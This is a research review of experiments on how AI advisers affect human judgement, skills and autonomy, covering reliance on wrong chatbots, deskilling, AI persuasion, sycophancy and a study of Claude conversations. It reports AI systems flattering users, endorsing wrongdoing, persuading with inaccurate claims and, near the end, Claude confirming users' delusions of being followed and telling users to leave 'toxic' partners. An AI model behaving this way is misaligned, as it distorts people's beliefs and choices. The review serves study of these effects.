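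In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so these averages understate the effect of consulting it. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

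The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answer was one that already tempts people, and those working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. Someone who thought hard, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having followed it. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender, and 20% as cognitive offloading, because the person overruled it and got the right answer. But they inferred this from the answers, without observing how anyone reached them. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it measures the errors that the chatbot added.

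Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't detectably less confident. This is consistent with Buijsman and colleagues' argument that AI lacks the warning signs of a broken tool.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. Those who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but in the first experiment they weren't reliably better at rejecting its answers once they had asked. The experiments didn't assign these traits at random, so the results don't show that teaching people to trust AI less would protect them.

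In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Working alone, they solved 33%, compared with 47% for people who had unlimited time. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, which more than made up for the lack of time, but only 12% when it was wrong.

### When surrender pays

In round numbers, having a chatbot with the right answer added 25 points to accuracy, and having one with the wrong answer took away 15. If an AI is right with probability r, the net effect of having it is therefore:

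25r − 15(1 − r) = 40r − 15

This is positive when r is above 0.375. The participants gained from an AI that was wrong about half the time, solving roughly 51% of the puzzles with it and 46% without it.

An AI can help even if it is wrong more often than right, because a person who copied every answer would gain whenever the AI was right more often than they were. People who solve 46% of the puzzles alone would therefore break even with an AI that was right 46% of the time. The actual break-even point was lower, presumably because participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

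The break-even point therefore depends on how good people are without help, as the third experiment shows. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overruled 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the other group. The last column gives the break-even point for each group, calculated without rounding:

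| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.31 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.53 |

Bonuses and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but also at solving the puzzles alone, so the AI had to be right more than half of the time to improve on their unaided results. When the chatbot was wrong, these people scored 19 points lower than when working alone, compared with 12 points lower for the others. That comparison is rough because each figure for working alone in the third experiment comes from one puzzle per person. Participants also got the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

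Suppose Ruth's adviser is right 90% of the time. If she resembled the people in the first experiment, having the adviser would raise her accuracy by 21 points. If she also caught every mistake it made and used her own judgement instead, she would gain only another 1.5 points, so checking it would hardly seem worthwhile. Shaw and Nave therefore say that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

But Ruth's accuracy now depends on the adviser staying reliable. If the company made it always give wrong answers, she would do 15 points worse than she could alone, and she would probably feel just as confident. The better the adviser had been, the less reason she would have had to check it. Surrender can therefore make her beliefs more accurate while giving someone else more control over them.

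The puzzles each have one right answer, so they test the competence that autonomy requires but measure very little about authenticity. Copying an AI's answer about the price of a ball doesn't compromise anyone's values. People may be more reluctant to copy an AI's view of what they should want from life, or less reluctant, because nothing would show them that the view was wrong.

### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

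Ruth might not notice, even over time, if her adviser were unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn which assistant to trust, and the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the right one.

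Even feedback worked only partly. In the first experiment, with 123 psychology students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question. This was a hard test because the researchers had picked a question each student felt unsure about. The students could tell roughly how often the assistant was wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Ruth would need to know which, because only deliberate misleading would mean that somebody was using the adviser against her. These assistants were also meant to persuade people as effectively as possible, so an ordinary chatbot that was wrong by mistake might persuade people less often.

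Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get such prompt feedback in real life. It may take years to learn whether financial or career advice was right, and the outcome also depends on many other things. If Ruth takes the job her adviser recommends, she never finds out how the other one would have gone. Some of her most important decisions will therefore probably lack the correction that helped people in these experiments.

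AI may also make people less aware of how little they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. People who won't admit they are unsure have less reason to get a second opinion.

### Working without the AI afterwards

People who rely on AI might also become less able, or less willing, to do without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, some participants solved problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, while others solved the same problems unaided. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three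 more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

The results for those last three problems, after the researchers had excluded people who failed basic checks, were:

| Experiment | People | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
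| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test by asking it for the answers. Only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group dropped out of the analysis, compared with 41 of the 163 in the other group. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those the other group lost.

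In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues first tested everyone on three easy fractions and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in solving fell from 16 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could easily be. The claim that AI makes people give up therefore depends mostly on the first experiment, which had the flaw, and on the third, which was the smallest.

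The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admissions test. People who had used AI skipped significantly more questions, although few people in either group skipped any. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text that quickly.

In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Hints may be harmless, but this comparison can't establish that, because participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access to it but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access. Since neither of these groups had used AI, the people who ignored it must have differed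 in some other way, such as motivation, that the pretest didn't reveal. Those who asked for hints may also have differed in such a way.

It is also unclear whether AI weakened people's abilities or only replaced practice. The group without AI had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems, and such practice improves performance. People who had spent those ten minutes watching television might also have done worse than this group. Lost practice may not explain the whole difference, however, because the scores of people who had asked AI for answers fell 10 percentage points from their pretest, while those of the group without AI hardly changed.

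Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Participants earned the same few dollars whether they tried or not, so someone who lost the AI without warning might reasonably have decided that three more fraction problems weren't worth the effort. Ruth would have much stronger reasons to persist if her adviser disappeared while she was deciding about an operation.

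### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something unfamiliar, unlike fractions, which most adults have done before. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could.

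The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, while the other group averaged 67%. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants had spent so long writing questions to the assistant that it saved them little time. The group without AI had run into more errors, and they may have learned by fixing them.

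The gap was largest for questions about finding faults in code, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The company sells AI tools to programmers, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz to limit the effect of syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can easily correct. The questions tested the skills people need to check an AI's work. If Buijsman and colleagues are right that a person can lose a skill and stay autonomous as long as she can supervise what she delegates, losing these skills would matter most.

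With only 52 people, the two groups could have differed by chance from the start. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a preliminary quiz about the general technique, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the final quiz, close to the average for the group without AI, while four who had the AI do everything averaged 39%. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average, 86%. These groups are too small to show that one way of using AI is better, and the people who asked better questions may already have been stronger programmers.

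In a larger study, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 university graduates puzzles that involved working out the order of six objects from a set of clues. They tested the graduates before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could ask a simulated AI for help. The AI was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object to some of them and the positions of three to others.

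The more generous help did no detectable harm on average. People who could learn three positions at a time did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI help. Those who could learn only one did somewhat worse, though the difference might be due to chance. Wu and colleagues think the smaller hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

The average combines different results for stronger and weaker participants. After the more generous help, people who had started in the stronger half placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.8 without AI, while people from the weaker half placed 2.6, compared with 3.4 without AI. Weaker participants asked for help sooner and more often, yet felt surest that they had found a strategy. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the people with the most to gain from practice would be the most likely to give it up, and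 they might not notice.

People who asked the AI for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later did worse than people without AI who had started at the same level. Lighter users did about as well as their counterparts. But heavy users chose to rely on the AI, so they may have differed from their counterparts in patience or interest, even with matching first scores.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this problem in a follow-up, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by giving 124 people either no AI, cheap help or more expensive help. People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those with expensive help, although that difference was statistically weak. Afterwards, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI. People who spent more of their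 time thinking before asking for help improved more, and the number of requests didn't matter once the researchers allowed for this. However, nobody was assigned to think for longer, so it might just be that keen people think more and also learn more.

### When AI helps people learn

AI has also improved what people can do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. The students worked in a supervised room, and their pay depended partly on how well they did.

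Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without it immediately afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help. The first test had only five questions, so the average gain was about a third of a question. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the difference.

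The results probably differ from those of the fraction experiments because the AI replaced different work. People doing fractions could have the AI solve the same kind of problem they would later face alone, whereas the students most often used it to explain concepts. The students spent 12% less time writing than the group without AI, and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Explanations from an AI can add to what people know, but having it do an exercise for them removes the practice that would have built the skill.

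Some students mainly had the AI write for them, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they no longer had it. Again, they had chosen to use it that way. A trial in high-school mathematics provides stronger evidence because the researchers assigned each group a kind of AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues found unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to support learning avoided most of this harm.

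The same review covers another experiment, in which Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference afterwards. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI helped customer-support workers learn on the job. Together, the experiments don't support a general claim that using AI makes people less capable.

### Whether the effects last

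Most of these experiments tested people within an hour of using AI, and the study of undergraduates followed them for a week, which is too short to show whether the effects last. Liu and colleagues worry that effects which appear after ten minutes could build up over years of daily use. That is possible, since each task handed to an AI is a missed chance to practise. But the effects could also fade as people learn when to rely on AI, or as they get used to working without it.

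In a study by Rani and colleagues lasting several weeks, a chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their unaided performance didn't improve on average over time, according to MIT Media Lab. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that, in the same study, accuracy on new questions straight after using AI declined from week to week. These results are suggestive, but the study has a serious gap. No group went without AI for the same period, so boredom or harder questions might explain the decline.

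Evidence from ordinary schoolwork covers many more people but is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It attributes this to cognitive surrender and argues that calculators and search engines didn't have the same effect because they left the reasoning to the student. The size of the effect varied with age and supervision, which fits cognitive surrender but could also reflect ordinary cheating on homework, in which students know they aren't learning.

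The long-term evidence is even thinner for working adults. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence for deskilling contested because it relies heavily on one observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies. None of these experiments followed anyone for years or measured autonomy directly. A person can lose either skill or autonomy without losing the other. Ruth, for example, could keep every skill she has but let her adviser decide how to use them.

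## Experiments on persuasion and personal advice

An adviser can change what Ruth believes or wants without weakening her skills. Whether that threatens her autonomy depends on how the adviser does it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose the company programs the adviser to steer Ruth towards a job in another city. If the adviser truthfully tells her that the job pays more, that is persuasion by reasons, and she can judge for herself whether the money is worth the move. If it falsely tells her that the vacancy closes tonight, that is deception. If it keeps telling her that someone as brave as she is would go, until refusing feels like cowardice, that is manipulation, because the praise would work equally well for a terrible job.

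Two tests separate these cases, and persuasion by reasons passes both. An influence fails the *disclosure test* if it wouldn't work once Ruth knew the relevant facts, including who was behind the message and what they wanted, because it then depends on deceiving her or keeping facts from her. It fails the *quality test* if it would work just as well when the case for the job was much worse, because it then bypasses her judgement.

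The quality test gives an awkward result when people can't tell good reasons from bad ones. A false salary figure may convince Ruth as easily as a true one, even though she is weighing salaries sensibly. The problem is the figure, not her reasoning, so it matters whether the people who supplied it knew or cared if it was true. This is the most important case in the persuasion experiments.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

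*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Averaged across versions of the AI, they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

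The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (freely available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
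| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about propaganda tailored to individuals. Psychological techniques weren't especially effective either. Models that appealed to the listener's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models were more persuasive when they made many checkable claims, each of which was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

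Across all the experiments, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as mostly accurate. The later version of GPT-4o was less accurate when instructed to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

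However, falsehood didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce more than twenty facts in a few minutes runs short of true ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier research, including experiments by Salvi and colleagues on personalised debate with GPT-4, suggested that AI might match or beat ordinary people at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against much stronger opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations and weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the political issues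 and had paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

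The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders who could send prepared material might do better in a real campaign.

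The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers offered the donors' group a new bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on what people gave.

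### Whether greater capability makes AI more persuasive

The general argument about freedom is that superior capability brings power, so it matters whether more capable AI is more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave several models the same additional training for conversation, and among these a tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasion by about 1.8 points. But size and persuasion were not reliably linked among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Choosing the most promising replies made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o.

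Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and comparing systems over a longer period suggests that capability matters more. According to the 2026 paper, early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match professional debaters. Current systems clearly beat them. Some of this progress may come from better instructions, since researchers have learned to ask the systems for facts. Speed explains the current systems' lead over the debaters, but earlier systems were fast too. The arguments themselves have improved enough to tie with those of elite debaters even at human speed.

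Greater general capability therefore probably makes AI somewhat more persuasive, but what people train and instruct it to do matters at least as much. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best AI, its makers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions it would argue for. By Pettit's standard, an unchecked power of this kind would threaten freedom even if no company ever used it.

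### Whether supplying facts strengthens autonomy

A natural reply is that these effects are modest, fade, and come from giving people information. Someone who changes her mind after hearing thirty relevant facts seems to be using her autonomy.

Much of this is right. The participants were paid to have conversations that few people would choose to have with a political campaign, and most of the effect disappeared within months. But even a brief shift could change someone's vote if it came the day before an election. Among people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. It is also unclear how talking to the same system every day, as Ruth does, affects someone, because each experiment measured the effect of single conversations.

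The point about facts is weaker. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims they heard were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The paper also cites experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them. Even a list of true statements can mislead if it omits everything that supports the other side.

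Still, people don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. So people may be good at judging arguments they can follow, but not at judging whether claims they can't check are true. If so, an AI that gives them a lot of information strengthens their autonomy when its claims are accurate and balanced, but they have to rely on its makers to ensure that.

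### Following advice about one's own life

Political opinions often matter little in practice to the people who hold them, unlike decisions about health or work. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested whether people act on AI advice about such personal matters. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed its advice.

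That figure may partly reflect suggestions that were easy to follow, or a wish to please the researchers, because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed the AI's advice. The trial also had no human advisers for comparison.

More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. But people with serious problems have good reason to follow sensible advice, and only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful. A filter caught all of those before anyone read them. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can influence important decisions, but not that people have stopped judging its advice.

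The advice did not make people measurably happier either. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Giving the AI personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their later well-being, but it was still no higher than the hobby group's. Some good advice, such as to retrain for a new career, would take much longer than three weeks to improve someone's well-being.

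Other studies also suggest that any emotional benefit is brief. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that short chats with an AI improved people's mood more than writing about the same topics in a journal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month of conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Poor advice may not explain the lack of lasting benefit, since experts in *When AI Gives Advice* ranked AI's advice above the most popular advice on Reddit.

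Akbulut and colleagues had 992 participants talk with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants came to see the AI as slightly more competent, felt slightly closer to it and became slightly more willing to act on its advice. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations or giving it details from a questionnaire made little difference to most of these trends.

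By the end, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose AI had the questionnaire were not. Every group used an AI, so some of these changes might have come from thinking about relationships or answering the same questions for five days, rather than from the AI.

### Flattery

An adviser can also influence people by telling them that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

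In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

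Nobody in the experiment talked to a neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from criticism making the other group doubt themselves. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions, not whether anyone later apologised.

This influence fails the quality test, because the AI endorsed people whether or not they had behaved well. It might still pass part of the disclosure test. In another experiment, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people, though warning them that the AI would endorse almost anything might do more.

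An AI's flattery may also affect whom people turn to for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People with the flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI.

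The differences are small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Flattery also didn't make participants detectably less humble about their own opinions. But if Ruth began to find her friends less worth consulting, she would lose some of the people most likely to tell her that her adviser was wrong.

People may choose a flattering adviser knowingly. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. They chose it mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because they thought it gave the most objective advice. Wanting comfort is not irrational, and a person who wants it can still look for criticism elsewhere. The danger is greater if they mistake comfort for an impartial opinion, and participants in Cheng's experiments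 often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

### Why people treat AI as a superior judge

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare hearing a mind in a chatbot's words to seeing a face in the clouds. Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. The impression of a mind may persist even when people know the speaker is a computer. The researchers warn that this impression can weaken people's independence of judgement by leading them to interpret a system's output as if it came from a mind like their own.

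Visible reasoning may strengthen this effect. Many AI systems write out a series of steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and some show users these steps or a summary. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text can make a system look like a careful thinker whose conclusions deserve trust, even though it doesn't always reflect how the system reached its answer.

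They don't think seeming human is enough to make people defer, since one wouldn't ask most people to calculate a dose of medicine. A human-like manner makes an AI seem capable of judgement, and apparent expertise then makes its judgement seem worth following.

This argument is conceptual, but some of Cheng's results fit it. A warm, human-like style didn't change how much flattery affected people's judgement, but people who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more. The cause might also run the other way, since people who enjoy being told they are right may then see the adviser as objective.

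Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking AI to give users reasons for its answers. That seems to go too far. Without reasons, Ruth could only accept or reject the advice, and the experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests that seeing a bad justification helps people reject bad advice. Reasons can also be useful even if they don't describe how the AI reached its answer. If the adviser says a pension charges high fees, she can look up the fees. The reasons mislead her only if she takes them as proof of careful thought and doesn't check.

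The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that false beliefs about what an AI is reduce users' autonomy. The disclosure test suggests that they do so when they guide a choice, as when Ruth follows the adviser because she believes it cares about her and would stop if she learned that it didn't. If she only wants to know the current mortgage rate, the same belief doesn't affect her decision.

A company that gives its product an affectionate manner to create such beliefs comes close to deceiving its users, even if everything the product writes about mortgages is true. But telling users that they are talking to a machine would correct only one possible mistake. Cheng's participants were just as susceptible to flattery when they believed it came from an AI, so assuming that a machine has no reason to take their side may be the more dangerous mistake.

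## Evidence from real use of AI

In an experiment, researchers decide what people ask an AI and when they lose access to it, so only records of ordinary use can show how often people hand over their judgement when nobody has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale attempt to count such cases. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

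### What the researchers count as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment in people's beliefs, value judgements and actions. They illustrate all three with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might leave her with accurate beliefs but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might understand the facts and value the forest, but be short of time and let the AI write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

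The word "situational" limits the claim. A prisoner with few options can still understand her position and act on her own values, so she could count as empowered under this definition. The definition therefore leaves out domination. Ruth might hold true beliefs and act on her own values while relying on an adviser whose owner could turn it against her at any time.

The researchers also deny that deskilling, deference or changed behaviour is disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go. Children defer to their parents, some adults choose to live under another person's authority, and most technology changes what people do. On this account, these disempower people only if they lead to false beliefs, inauthentic values or actions that don't fit their values. Buijsman and colleagues would agree about lost skills, but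 philosophers who require substantive independence would disagree about deference.

The researchers couldn't observe what users valued or what they did after the chat, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what she understands about her own health. The doctor could disempower her, but whether this happens depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers best for herself.

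Some of the ratings come closer to recording harm than others. A conversation gets a severe rating for beliefs if the AI confirms a delusion or invents information, so the AI has already done something wrong. It gets a severe rating for values or actions if the user hands over moral judgement or many decisions to the AI, even if all the advice is excellent.

### How often it happens

A small version of Claude first set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's private messages. Anthropic gives these rates:

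| What the conversation might distort | Moderate | Severe | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI on ethical questions |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

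At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 77,000 of every 100 million conversations would be rated severe for beliefs. Sharma and colleagues do nearly the same calculation for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. They expect rates to differ substantially between companies, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole industry.

These rates are also per conversation, not per person. Suppose every user has three conversations a day. If the severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, 57% of users would have at least one within a year. If they happened only to people who had one every day, about 1 user in 430 would be affected. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so their figures are consistent with both possibilities.

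Claude's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter a lot. If Claude had wrongly given a severe rating for beliefs to one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,150 severe cases. A test meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs. The researchers don't claim precision, and the rates are safer to treat as orders of magnitude.

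Anthropic was also studying its own product, Claude, and using Claude as the judge. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which benefits if the rates are low. Claude might overlook a slant in values that it shares, and no simple fact would expose the mistake. But the company published several unflattering findings, and the researchers released their instructions to Claude so that others could run the same test on other chatbots. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so worrying results would have supported their theory. It is hard to say which way any bias would run.

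### Personal questions and willing users

The cases were most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating. The rate was about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Ruth asks her adviser about her health and life choices, so the average rate would understate her risk.

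The problem in these conversations was usually that Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, especially about what other people were thinking. It seldom invented falsehoods. Claude gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and the users built larger theories on those replies. In romantic conflicts, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. It also scripted whole courtships, including which emojis to use and an instruction to wait three or four hours before replying.

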